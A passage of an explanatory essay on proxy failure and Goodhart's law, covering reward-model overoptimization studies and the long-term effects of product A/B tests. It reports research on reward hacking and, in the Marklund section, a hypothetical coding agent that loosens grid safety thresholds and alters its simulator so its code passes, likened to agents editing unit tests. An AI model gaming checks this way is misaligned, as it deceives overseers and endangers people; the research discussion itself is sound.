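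Neth proposes two other conditions. One, *Minimal Balance*, requires that in every feasible state with the highest true utility, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum. When this condition holds, maximizing the proxy can't produce the best outcome. The first example satisfies it because *y* is 3.32 at the best point, which is above its minimum. Neth also describes a university department that maximizes its number of publications. The department might benefit from publishing many more papers that are each slightly less significant, but its research would not be at its best if none of them had any significance.

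Neth defends Minimal Balance by comparing the features to people bargaining over a fixed sum, where the best settlement would leave something for the people the proxy doesn't represent. The comparison supports Minimal Balance only loosely, because features, unlike people, can't refuse a bargain that leaves them with nothing. A feature may also be worth giving up entirely, as *x* was in the second example.

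Missing the best outcome is also a mild failure, since the result may still be much better than today. *Actual Balance* therefore compares outcomes with the present. It holds when some omitted feature is currently above its minimum and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the current state. Maximizing the proxy must then eventually leave things worse than at the start. Utility can't exceed 4.25 when *y* is zero, so the condition holds at (3, 3), where utility is already higher, and fails at (2, 2), where it is lower. It holds for the department if its papers currently have some significance and no number of worthless papers would make up for losing that significance.

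Actual Balance also requires less agreement about welfare than Compactness does. Compactness can hold on one numerical scale of utility and fail on another that ranks the states in the same order. Actual Balance depends only on the ranking, which can be incomplete. People who disagree about how to weigh friendship against knowledge can still agree that a state without any friendship would be worse than the present.

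Actual Balance is harder to assess for long-run welfare, because whether it holds depends on how much *y* includes. If *y* is the whole of a person's life after the test, the condition almost certainly holds, since no fortnight could make up for the worst possible decades. But the first premise is then implausible, because a homework app can't make those decades as bad as they could be. If *y* includes only what the app affects, such as how much algebra a pupil retains, the first premise is plausible again but the second is disputable, because some people would happily give up their algebra for many hours of free time. The argument is strongest when a product greatly affects something important that its developers don't measure, as a companion chatbot might affect a lonely person's friendships.

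### How much maximizing the proxy loses

Neth defines two measures of the harm:

- *Ideal proxy loss* is the highest affordable true utility minus the true utility reached by maximizing the proxy.
- *Actual proxy loss* is the true utility of the starting state minus the true utility reached by maximizing the proxy.

In the first example, ideal proxy loss is 6.64 − 4.25, or about 2.4, from either starting point. Actual proxy loss is 6 − 4.25 = 1.75 from (3, 3) and 4 − 4.25 = −0.25 from (2, 2), where the negative sign means a gain.

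Measuring true utility can itself use up a lot of utility, and the ideal proxy loss limits how much is worth giving up. Finding and maximizing true utility is better than maximizing the proxy if it uses less than 2.4 units, but it may still be worse than doing nothing. Starting from (3, 3), if measurement uses 2 units, the net result is 4.64, which is more than the 4.25 from maximizing the proxy but less than the original 6.

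As technology improves, actual loss can also fall while ideal proxy loss grows. Neth's example doesn't show this because its cost limit is fixed. Suppose better technology raises the limit from 20 to 65 while the optimizer keeps *y* at zero. It can then raise *x* to 6, which returns someone who started at (3, 3) to her original utility, so she has no actual loss. But the highest utility possible within the limit has risen to about 10, so ideal proxy loss has grown from 2.4 to 4. A company could truthfully tell its users that they are no worse off than before, even though its product now falls further short of what it could do for them.

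### Where the argument stops

The first premise describes the state in which the proxy is as high as it can go. It doesn't specify when utility will start to fall, or even at what proxy score. If the cost limit in the example were 40 instead of 20, *x* could rise from 3 to 5 before *y* had to fall, and utility would reach 8. A company that knew only that *x* was 3.5 could not tell whether its limit was 20 or 40. Neth accepts that his results concern the long run, but thinks it foolish to hope that we will all be dead before proxies fail. Experiments with reward models have produced curves that rise and fall in a similar way, so optimization does sometimes reach the point where utility starts to fall.

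A lower bound on *y* can also prevent the harm. If a law or a professional standard kept *y* from dropping below 2, maximizing *x* from (3, 3) would end at (4, 2), where utility is the same as at the start. A bound of 3 would leave utility at its peak of 6.58. Optimizers also often lack the control they have in the model. A school may be able to neglect music to raise its mathematics scores, but it can't stop pupils from playing at home.

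Neth nevertheless concludes that procedures which maximize a fixed function, including cost-benefit analysis, are often self-defeating in the long run. According to decision theory, the study of rational choice, people should maximize utility. But any utility function simple enough to write down is open to proxy failure, because one that captured everything people value would be too complicated. One reply is that nobody has to write the function down, because anyone whose preferences are consistent in certain ways already behaves as if maximizing some utility function. Neth answers that an AI system with perfectly consistent preferences could still kill everyone, because consistency permits any goal.

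This claim seems too strong for many ordinary uses of cost-benefit analysis. A transport ministry that compares ten road schemes chooses from a short list, and the people who drew up that list usually gave some thought to things the analysis omits. Training an AI system comes closer to searching every possible option for the one with the best score, which is one of Neth's two reasons for special concern about AI. The other is that a system used around the world can repeat the same failure at a scale no individual could match.

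### Whether every pursuit of goals risks proxy failure

John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, argue that the problem goes well beyond AI. They use "proxy failure" for any case in which a proxy diverges from its goal, and claim that every complex system that pursues goals is at risk of it.

In Hanoi in 1902, French colonial officials who feared bubonic plague paid residents for dead rats, and later for rats' tails alone. People soon saw live rats without tails in the city, perhaps because catchers had left them to breed. Some residents farmed rats and released them when the scheme ended, so the rat population surged. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the goal suffers because the optimizer diverts resources from it. Rat farming in Hanoi also worked directly against the goal of having fewer rats, which shows that a proxy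 can fail even when resources are plentiful.

John and colleagues give three reasons why anyone with a complex goal ends up using an imperfect proxy. People often can't observe the goal itself; officials in Hanoi, for example, could not count every rat. They can't foresee everything others might do to raise the proxy. They also need to rank their options consistently, which tends to reduce many considerations to one score. Pressure away from the goal then arises if the proxy has consequences, such as pay or selection, and some ways of raising it serve the goal less well than others.

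Maximizing a partial measure can sacrifice what it leaves out even when nobody cheats. In John and colleagues' account of addiction, the brain uses dopamine signals as a proxy for the value of an action. A drug raises the signal directly, so the brain overvalues taking the drug and the person neglects food or friends, even though no part of the brain intends to deceive another.

John and colleagues don't claim that every proxy fails. The pressure on a proxy may meet resistance, and they say in an interview published by the University of Bonn (2023) that the pressure need not make a measure useless. Some signals in nature remain reliable because animals can't fake them. School grades can rise everywhere and still distinguish better pupils from worse ones. These qualifications are sensible, but they make the general claim hard to test, because whenever a proxy keeps working, a defender can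 say that something must have held the pressure back. John and colleagues acknowledge that their link between a system's complexity and its risk of failure still needs rigorous testing.

The journal published 20 commentaries alongside the paper, several of which question who decides what the goal is. A peahen that chooses a mate by his tail may seem to be using it as a proxy for healthy offspring, but Nonacs argues that her true goal is successful offspring. A son with an attractive tail will himself find mates, so the tail is part of that success. Pernu says that in addiction "there's a success" from the dopamine system's point of view. John and colleagues answer that a proxy succeeds or fails only relative to a goal that someone has specified. Likewise, whether a product succeeds when it raises revenue but makes its users lonelier depends on whether the goal is revenue or users' welfare,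 and the theory provides no way to choose between them.

The psychologists Tomer Ullman and Sophie Bridgers object that some failures don't involve a measurable proxy. For example, a landlord asks a tenant to do some weeding, and the tenant pulls up three weeds and stops. He understood the request but chose to exploit its wording. People normally work out what a speaker means, and engineers do the same without noticing when they read a training objective. Most machines are not built to infer the intention behind the objective they optimize. Ullman and Bridgers conclude that engineers often go wrong because they don't realize they have given the machine a different goal, rather than because they failed to predict every consequence of a proxy. Current language models are usually good at working out what a user means, but the problem remains in training because the procedure adjusts the model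 towards a higher score.

Milind Watve, an independent researcher, doubts that anyone will correct a failing proxy when the goal is hard to define. Academic journals want citations and researchers want papers in prestigious journals, so each has a reason to support the other's metric. Universities save time by counting publications instead of reading them. Eventually, Watve argues, people treat publications as scientific progress. In business, by contrast, he says senior managers can see profits directly and replace any lower-level metric that stops contributing to profit.

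John and colleagues similarly expect a proxy to diverge less from its goal when whoever sets it is also under pressure, as a company is from its competitors. How much this protects users depends on what the companies are competing for. An AI company loses money if its engagement metric stops predicting profit, so it has a reason to change the metric. Competition gives it little reason, though, to change a metric that still predicts profit but no longer predicts how well users will be living in ten years.

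## How hard a metric is pushed

Neth's argument about omitted features concerns a metric that is as high as it can go, and few metrics ever get there. A company puts little optimization pressure on a metric when it compares two layouts and keeps the better one, and far more when it generates 100,000 layouts and keeps the best. Researchers can measure that pressure, for example by the number of options the optimizer chooses among or by how far training has moved a model from its starting point. They can then ask at what pressure the goal stops improving, and whether it falls afterwards.

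### Four ways for a metric and a goal to come apart

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. A Spanish-learning app can illustrate all four. Its developers want users to be able to hold a conversation a year from now, but they rely on what they can measure within a week.

Suppose the developers try 50 lesson designs on small groups and keep the one with the best scores on Friday's quiz. The winning design is probably good, but its group was probably also lucky. If lasting differences between the designs account for half of the variance in scores and luck for the other half, and both follow a bell curve, a design that scores 10 points above average can be expected to be only 5 points better than average. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the *regressional* effect, and it affects every inexact metric. The design will probably disappoint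 the developers, but choosing it doesn't harm users, since the top scorer is still the most likely to be the best.

The *extremal* effect appears when a metric leaves the range in which people observed its relationship to the goal. Users who practise for 30 minutes a day may speak better after a year than those who practise for five minutes, so the developers lengthen the lessons. At three hours a day, tired users give up. Sometimes the developers have fitted too simple a relationship, such as a straight line through the beginning of a curve. In other cases the relationship changes at some boundary. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for.

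Perhaps users who log in every day of their first week also speak better a year later, because motivated people do both. If the app sends reminders until everyone logs in daily, log-ins rise but motivation doesn't, and early log-ins no longer predict who will speak well. This is the *causal* effect, in which the intervention removes the correlation. Similarly, a teacher who trains pupils in general test-taking skills will weaken the correlation between their scores on two tests.

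The *adversarial* effect requires other people with goals of their own. If the app pays its human tutors based on the star ratings pupils give straight after a lesson, some tutors will avoid difficult grammar and praise bad pronunciation. People in Hanoi responded to the rat bounty in the same way, by farming rats.

These mechanisms often occur together, but they respond differently to pressure on the metric. The regressional shortfall grows steadily as developers choose from more designs. Extremal failure may not appear until the metric passes some point, and may then be severe. A causal link can break at the first intervention, however mild. Adversarial failure depends mostly on how much other people stand to gain.

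### Rare, large errors

The regressional effect is harmless in the Spanish example because luck follows a bell curve, which makes very large errors extremely rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study other kinds of error. They write the metric as the goal plus a gap, and most of their results assume that the two are independent. They prove that the outcome of strong selection depends on the *tails* of the distributions of the goal and the gap, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare.

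For example, suppose half of a company's proposed changes benefit users in the long run (value 1) and half do nothing (value 0). The two-week metric equals this value plus a gap that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 0.5. The gap follows a bell curve in one version of the example and a heavier-tailed distribution (Student's t with three degrees of freedom) in the other. The metric's correlation with the true value is 0.71 in both versions. The company ships only the changes that score highest on the metric.

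| Changes shipped | Share beneficial, bell-curve gap | Share beneficial, heavy-tailed gap |
|---|---|---|
| Top half | 84% | 91% |
| Top 26% | 96% | 96% |
| Top 1.2% | 99.9% | 87% |
| Top 0.2% | over 99.9% | 76% |
| Top 0.003% | over 99.9% | 58% |

To score above 3, a beneficial change needs a gap above 2 and a useless one needs a gap above 3. Under the bell curve, a gap above 2 is about 32,000 times as common as a gap above 3, so nearly every high scorer is beneficial. Under the heavy tail, it is only about three times as common. As the company selects harder, it then mostly picks changes with large errors, and the beneficial share falls back towards the 50% that the company would get by choosing at random.

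El-Mhamdi and Hoang find the same contrast in general form. If the goal and the gap both follow bell curves, the goal keeps improving as selection gets stricter. If the goal has an upper limit and the gap has an exponential tail, the goal levels off, which they call a *weak* Goodhart's law because further optimization is useless but harmless. If the gap instead follows a power law, whose tail is heavier still, the goal rises and then falls, which is the *strong* form. When the goal has a heavier tail than the gap, as it might in a search for a few enormously valuable ideas, the metric becomes more reliable as selection gets stricter. In the worst case, the gap is not independent of the goal but is largest for the most harmful options, and strong selection can then make the expected goal fall without limit.

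They also suggest how selective one can safely be when the gap is heavy-tailed. With a correlation of 0.9 between the metric and the goal, one can choose roughly the top half of the options, and with a correlation of 0.99, one can choose the top 14%. Choosing the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. These figures are rough because they extrapolate from a limiting case in which the gap is very small. In the table above, choosing the top quarter still helps even though the correlation is only 0.71.

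Feedback between a product and its users is one plausible source of heavy tails. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a recommender that serves 100 items to a user whose tastes drift towards what she has already seen. The test for choosing a recommender measures her original taste correctly but gives it ten times too much weight relative to the drift. Across 100,000 candidate recommenders, the test score has a correlation of 0.8 with her true satisfaction. The best candidate gives her a satisfaction of 56,539, while the one with the highest test score gives her 986. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't offer this as compelling evidence about real platforms, but it shows that the top scorer can be far worse than the best candidate even when the correlation is 0.8.

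### The rise and fall in language models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how performance on a goal changes as language models of the GPT-3 generation are optimized harder for a proxy. Human ratings at every point would have cost too much, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. The researchers had the gold model judge 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and recorded the gold score as optimization proceeded.

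They applied the pressure in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the language model writes *n* answers to a request, and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. Reinforcement learning, as in RLHF, changes the language model itself.

Gao and colleagues used the *KL divergence* to measure how far either method had moved the model. For each answer, the optimized model's probability of giving it is divided by the original model's. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the optimized model's answers. It is zero if the model hasn't changed. For small changes it grows roughly with the square of the change, so they take its square root, *d*, as the distance. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

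Two curves fitted the gold scores well, each starting from zero for the original model:

- for best-of-n sampling, gold score = *d*(α − β*d*)
- for reinforcement learning, gold score = *d*(α − β log *d*)

A larger α makes the gold score rise faster, and a larger β makes it start falling sooner. The best-of-n curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β). The example below uses invented coefficients, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

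| Answers per request (*n*) | Distance *d* | Gold score (invented coefficients) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3.00 | 0.75 |

With about 24 million answers per request, the gain would disappear. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1). If α is 1 and β is 0.5, also invented values, the peak is at a distance of about 2.7, and the gold score returns to zero at about 7.4. Distances aren't comparable across the two methods, because reinforcement learning moves the model much further for the same gain. In the experiments, the proxy score kept rising after the gold score began to fall, so a developer who watched only the proxy would have seen steady progress.

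Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data with *n* up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for *n* up to 60,000. They think the downturn is mainly extremal, because regressional error that follows a bell curve can slow an improvement but never reverse it. Extremal error could arise, for example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data and the proxy rewarded length well beyond the point where it helps. Because the gold model replaces the raters, the curves can't include any loss that arises when raters choose answers that only look good, a large omission that Gao and colleagues acknowledge. Any gap between what raters like and what is good for users over years would add to the loss the curves show.

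### What moves the peak

As the proxy reward model grew, β fell smoothly, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More rating data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did hardly better than chance.

Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. Surprisingly, the gold score peaked at almost the same distance for both. The larger model gained less because it started out better, but it did not exploit the proxy's errors more than the smaller one did. Two sizes are weak evidence about today's far larger models. Gao and colleagues also warn that their models were not capable enough to actively manipulate a reward model, and that their curves may not hold for models that are.

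Some later methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on people's choices, but the peak remains. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as answer length.

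Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of rating data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) supply one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score each could produce with up to 8,192 answers per request. The peak gain rose roughly in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, a quantity that grows by a factor of only 1.4 between 600 comparisons and 300,000.

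Their theory also gives a rule for how far to optimize. The KL divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as much data justifies raising the divergence by only about 2.3. A developer who wants to optimize much harder can't make that safe just by collecting more comparisons of the same kind.

The slow growth is better established than its exact form. With clean labels, the formula explains 97% to 99% of the variation in peak scores, and about 95% when noise changes a third of the labels. A plain logarithm fits almost as well for the smallest proxy, while growth in proportion to the data, or to its square root, fits far worse. Aouad and colleagues selected and reweighted answers from a fixed model rather than training one, so they leave open whether the rule holds for training or for human raters.

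### How often the goal falls

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues tested how often the true reward falls as an agent is pushed harder to maximize a proxy. They used many small simulated worlds, such as grids and trees, in which an agent moves about and collects rewards. For each world they drew a true reward and a second reward at random, then blended the two to make ten proxies at increasing distances from the true reward. They trained agents on each proxy under rising pressure. The true reward dropped below its earlier peak in 19.3% of 30,400 cases, which they describe as "common (albeit not universal)".

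They explain the falls geometrically. Each way an agent could behave in one of these worlds corresponds to a point in a many-sided solid. Training on a proxy moves the agent through the solid in a straight line, which also raises the true reward as long as the directions that increase the proxy and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart. When the agent reaches a face of the solid, it can only move along it, which may lower the true reward. This is less likely when the two directions are close. In the simulations, closer proxies tended to produce smaller falls and later peaks, but both correlations were modest, at about 0.3.

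Agents that discounted later rewards more heavily also showed slightly smaller falls. Karwowski and colleagues discounted the true reward at the same rate as the proxy, so a short-sighted agent in their simulations also had a short-sighted goal. The result therefore doesn't show that short horizons would help a company that cares about its users' later lives. The 19.3% figure doesn't carry over to products either, because it depends on how they sampled the worlds and rewards, and product metrics aren't chosen at random.

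### What a good record is worth

A metric that is safe under light pressure may be unsafe under heavy pressure, so its past reliability is limited evidence that it will stay reliable when pushed harder. In the example of the shipped changes, when the company ships the top half, 91% of the changes chosen by the heavy-tailed metric are beneficial, against 84% for the bell-curve metric. A company that had used both metrics this way for years would reasonably prefer the heavy-tailed one, but that metric would be the worse of the two once the company began to pick one change in 500. The company would also have had little warning, because a gap above 2 occurs about once in 320 proposals, and a company that had tested 100 would probably never have seen one.

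Pressure can also build without anyone deciding to apply more. Drawing two options at random from a large pool and keeping the better one adds about 0.19 to the KL divergence. If successive choices are independent, 21 of them add up to about 4, the same as picking the best of 147 answers once. A company that runs hundreds of A/B tests on one metric is therefore pushing it quite hard, even though each test pushes it only slightly.

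In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, a capable enough agent pursuing a fixed objective defined only by outcomes does worse than one that knows nothing. In one of their hypothetical examples, a robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximizes an objective unrelated to what people want, such as the output of another untrained network, is likely to cause a catastrophe. An objective that reflects part of what people want can also be dangerous. In another example, a coding agent that manages an electricity grid is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. It loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. They compare this with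 reports of coding agents that modify unit tests to improve their benchmark scores.

They argue that preventing such outcomes would require an objective containing an impractical amount of information about what people want. This conclusion depends on the strong assumption that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of others. They relax it to let an agent generalize perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups. Human values have more structure than that, so the theorem is better evidence that extreme optimization can be dangerous than that making it safe would take an impractical amount of information.

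Marklund and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result, Goldilocks' Law. For any limit on how much information an objective can contain, some objective within that limit will improve on the starting point if the agent pursues it gently enough. The result doesn't cover every bad metric, but the experiments suggest that a decent proxy often helps for quite a while. In about four-fifths of Karwowski and colleagues' cases, the true reward never fell below an earlier peak. Choosing the top quarter of the proposed changes raises the beneficial share from 50% to 96%, whichever tail the gap has. Most of the benefit may also come early. On the invented best-of-n curve, choosing the best of 16 answers gives 90% of the largest possible gain, and increasing n to 147 adds the remaining 10%.

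## Why early effects and lasting effects can point in opposite directions

A developer who chooses a good metric and optimizes it only lightly can still do harm by relying on early results. Suppose a company measures exactly what it cares about, how much its users benefit, and tests a single change rather than picking the one with the best result among thousands. The benefit rises in the first week, but a year later it is lower than it would have been without the change. The effect reverses because of how users respond over months, and the test ends before most of them have responded.

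### How an effect changes after the first week

Some effects fade because people try things just because they are new. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, most of whom agreed that novelty effects are common. At Pinterest, an image-sharing site, a test of badges raised daily users by 7% at first but by only 2.5% later. Fading novelty alone only shrinks a gain, but novelty can also hide a lasting loss. If curiosity about a redesign raises use by 3% for a month while a clumsier menu permanently lowers it by 1%, a two-week test will show a 2% gain, but use will end up 1% lower than before the redesign.

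Users also learn what a product is worth to them. A reader who has opened five misleading headlines may skip the sixth, and may start skipping honest ones too. This learning takes several bad experiences, so the loss arrives late. In search engines, worse results can look like success. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*, a Microsoft paper, explains that poor results make people search more at first, because they have to try again, but later drive them away. When Microsoft deliberately made Bing's results less relevant in an experiment, users put more effort into rewording their queries but gradually came back less often.

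Habits make an effect grow over time. If using an app today makes someone want it more tomorrow, a feature that adds five minutes a day in the first week may add ten by the third month. A short test then understates the increase in use and any harm the extra use causes.

Finally, an app's average rating can rise because unhappy users leave. Suppose 700 of an app's 1,000 users rate it 8 out of 10 and the other 300 rate it 3, for an average of 6.5. If 200 of the unhappy users quit, the average among those who remain rises to about 7.4, although nobody likes the app any better. A company can avoid this mistake in a randomized test by counting everyone it assigned to each group, including those who left. Short tests can also miss people who visit rarely, and Sigerson and colleagues warn that a change may affect these people differently.

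### Drawing down trust

Users' trust carries over from one week to the next, so a company can use it up faster than it rebuilds. Suppose an app sends a user five notifications a week, and she opens 40% of them, or two. The company then doubles the number to ten. At first she still trusts the notifications, so she opens four. But many of the new ones are dull, and if they keep coming she will eventually open only 15%, or 1.5 a week on average. Each week, the share she opens falls by a tenth of the gap between its current level and 15%.

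| Week after the change | Share opened | Opened that week | Total gain or loss so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 4.00 | +2.0 |
| 2 | 38% | 3.75 | +3.8 |
| 8 | 27% | 2.70 | +10.2 |
| 17 | 20% | 1.96 | +12.3 |
| 26 | 17% | 1.68 | +10.4 |
| 52 | 15% | 1.51 | −1.1 |

In a two-week test, the change almost doubles the number of notifications opened. Weekly openings don't fall below the original two until week 17. A company that counted all openings since the change would still favour it after six months, and would not see a net loss until week 50.

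Repairing the damage then looks like a mistake. If the company goes back to five notifications a week in the second year, the user still opens only 15% of them at first, or 0.75 a week, half as many as just before the reversal. Her trust recovers at the same slow rate, and she doesn't open more than 1.5 a week until week 10. A company that relied on two-week tests would approve the original change and later reject its reversal.

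Sigerson and colleagues report that when Facebook began sending people only relevant notifications, they spent less time on Facebook at first. After a year, they were spending more time on it than the control group.

### How Google measured what users had learned

Search advertising gives a company a strong reason to think in the short term, because adding an ad can bring in money the same day. Google's search advertising group suspected that users were learning to ignore ads (*ads blindness*) or to pay them more attention (*ads sightedness*). In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain how they measured this learning.

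Running an ordinary A/B test for longer didn't solve the problem. A test group that sees more advertisements will click on more of them because there are more to click, and this immediate effect is often much larger than any change in attitude. The immediate effect also shifts with the season and other updates to the system. Hohnhold and colleagues found it basically impossible to correct for these shifts with a statistical model, so they changed the experiment.

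The researchers' first method was to add a *post-period*. For several months, one group saw the new advertising system and the other saw the old one. Then, in the post-period, both groups got the same system. Since they were now looking at the same kind of page, any difference between them had to come from what they had experienced earlier. However, the researchers learned nothing with this method until the treatment had ended.

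To track the learning as it happened, the researchers added another group that also saw the new system. Each day, they drew a fresh set of members for this group from a large pool of users who almost always saw the old system. (They actually sampled cookies, the small files a site uses to recognise a browser, rather than users.) On any given day, they could then compare people who had seen the new system for months with people who were seeing it almost for the first time.

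Suppose that users of the old system click on 100 advertisements per thousand searches. Users who see the extra advertisements only today click on 110, and users who have seen them for three months click on 104. An ordinary test would compare 104 with 100, a gain of 4. Including the one-day group separates that gain into an immediate gain of 10 and a loss of 6 from learning. If the loss is still growing, the gain of 4 may not last.

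Hohnhold and colleagues tracked ten changes to the number of advertisements and how Google ranked them. Depending on the change, users became more or less willing to click, quickly at first and then more slowly as they approached a new stable level. Curves with the same learning rate fitted all ten changes reasonably well. *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), the research paper on the same work, attributes the learning to the quality of the advertisements users had already seen or clicked, including their relevance and the quality of the pages they linked to. Users who had seen better advertisements became more willing to click on the next one.

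Google acted on these results in 2011 by changing the formula that decides which ads appear and in what order, giving more weight to users' satisfaction after a click. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business. They conclude that the idea "more ads equals more money" is misguided in the long run, even though short tests might support it.

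This is a company's account of its own success, but the design is convincing. A fault in the experiment, such as bias in which cookies survive for months, would be unlikely to track the quality of the advertisements so closely. The evidence that the finding applies widely is weaker. Each study took about three months, so the researchers had few studies for building a predictive model, and they found changes to the page's design much harder to model than changes to the advertisements. They also measured clicks rather than welfare, so they would have missed any harm that didn't change how people clicked.

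An experiment at Facebook suggests that heavy advertising doesn't always make a service worse for its users. Since 2013, the company has shown no ads to a random 0.5% of them. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* argues for a test this long because users can take a while to adjust. In 2022, researchers surveyed more than 53,000 users with and without ads, using choices with real incentives to measure how much they valued Facebook, and found no statistically detectable difference between the two groups. People who had already left because of the ads would probably not have been in the survey, so the result may miss some of the harm.

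### How often effects reverse

Most workshop participants did not see reversals as a widespread concern. They thought published accounts exaggerate how often effects change sign, because a reversal makes a better story than an effect that continues. In a review of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months in 95% of cases. Microsoft researchers reported in 2012 that they could not find any experiment in which a statistically significant effect had become significant in the opposite direction.

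An effect can keep the same sign but grow enough to change a decision. Pandora, a music service, varied the number of audio advertisements over a multi-year experiment and found that some effects were more than twice as large after one year as after two months. Suppose more advertisements bring in $100 but drive away listeners worth $60 at two months and $130 at one year. A company that stopped measuring at two months would wrongly conclude that the advertisements were worth adding, even though it could already see listeners leaving.

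The reassuring figures cover only two months, so they may not hold over a year. Large platforms run at least 10,000 tests a year, and at the Netflix rate, one of them would make a different decision in about 500 cases. Companies usually stop tests early when the results are very good or very bad, so the tests that last long enough to reveal a reversal aren't typical. Sigerson and colleagues admit that systematic public evidence is scarce.

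Known reversals are also concentrated in areas that matter to users: content quality, pricing, and games that charge players aggressively and then lose them. Facebook removed some quality terms from the ranking formula for a random group of users, and the biggest effects came from the terms that had held back clickbait and pages built to carry ads. After a month, these users were more active by most measures, and about 0.4% more posts and other items appeared on their screens, but after two years they were less active than other users. When YouTube made "trashy" or tabloid-style videos less prominent, viewing time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but it had recovered after three months and later rose above that of a comparison group.

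All of these tests compare an early business metric with a later one. Even if the two always agreed, the later one could still differ from users' welfare.

### Engagement and what users say they want

Researchers can look for that difference by asking people about the material they see. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) surveyed 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replies or lingering on a tweet. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated both sets of tweets, mixed together in random order.

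The tweets Twitter selected were more partisan and more hostile towards the other political side than those in the chronological feed, by 0.24 standard deviations on each measure. They also expressed more anger (0.47) and made readers angrier (0.27), though slightly happier too (0.12). Readers felt worse about their political opponents after seeing them.

Participants rated the algorithm's tweets as slightly more worth seeing overall, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological feed. Twitter's own experiments had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so it increased engagement while selecting political tweets that users considered less worth seeing.

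This study is better evidence that the measure was wrong than that it was taken too early. Participants judged each tweet right after reading it, so the two measures disagreed immediately. The study cannot show whether a year of such tweets leaves people angrier. Guess and colleagues ran experiments on Facebook and Instagram for up to three months and found no significant effect of ranking algorithms on hostility between political camps. Milli and colleagues point out that those experiments could not detect one slow effect, in which writers learn what the algorithm rewards and produce more of it for everyone, including people in the comparison group.

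Ranking by stated wishes would have drawbacks too. Milli and colleagues re-sorted each person's roughly 20 tweets by how much that person wanted to see tweets like them, which reduced anger and partisanship. But the re-sorting did this mostly by removing tweets from the other political side, and hostility towards that side stayed about the same. Such a small set of tweets is weak evidence of what a platform could do with millions, but people who get the politics they ask for may hear less from their opponents.

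### Habits and time away from social media

Experiments that change how much people use social media can test the role of habit directly. For *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 and recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They paid a random group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, this group still used the apps 19 minutes less per day than the others, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less. About a fifth of the reduction therefore remained, as one would expect if using less makes it easier to keep using less.

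Participants knew about the payments three weeks in advance. Someone who took full account of habit would have started cutting down at once, to make the paid weeks easier. Participants' early reduction was only about 12% of what the economists' model predicted for such a person, and may have been zero. Yet they accurately predicted that they would use the apps less after the payments ended. They understood the habit but mostly ignored it when deciding how long to scroll that day, and an engagement metric records only how long they scrolled.

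In a separate treatment, Allcott and colleagues let people set daily time limits that they usually could not override straight away. Although nobody paid them to, 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them until the final weeks. Use fell by 22 minutes a day. People would also give up $4.20 on average for three more weeks of access to the limits, which makes sense only if they expected to want protection from their own later choices. After adding the effect of habit, the economists estimate that self-control problems account for 48 minutes of use a day, or 31%. That estimate depends on their model. Their surveys also walked participants through setting a limit, and offering one without that help would probably have reduced use by less.

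In a policy brief with the same title, *Digital addiction* (2026), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song report that the payments to use less raised an overall measure of well-being by only 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. The gain came mainly from better concentration and less distraction. Changes in happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety were not statistically significant, and neither was the overall gain from the time limits.

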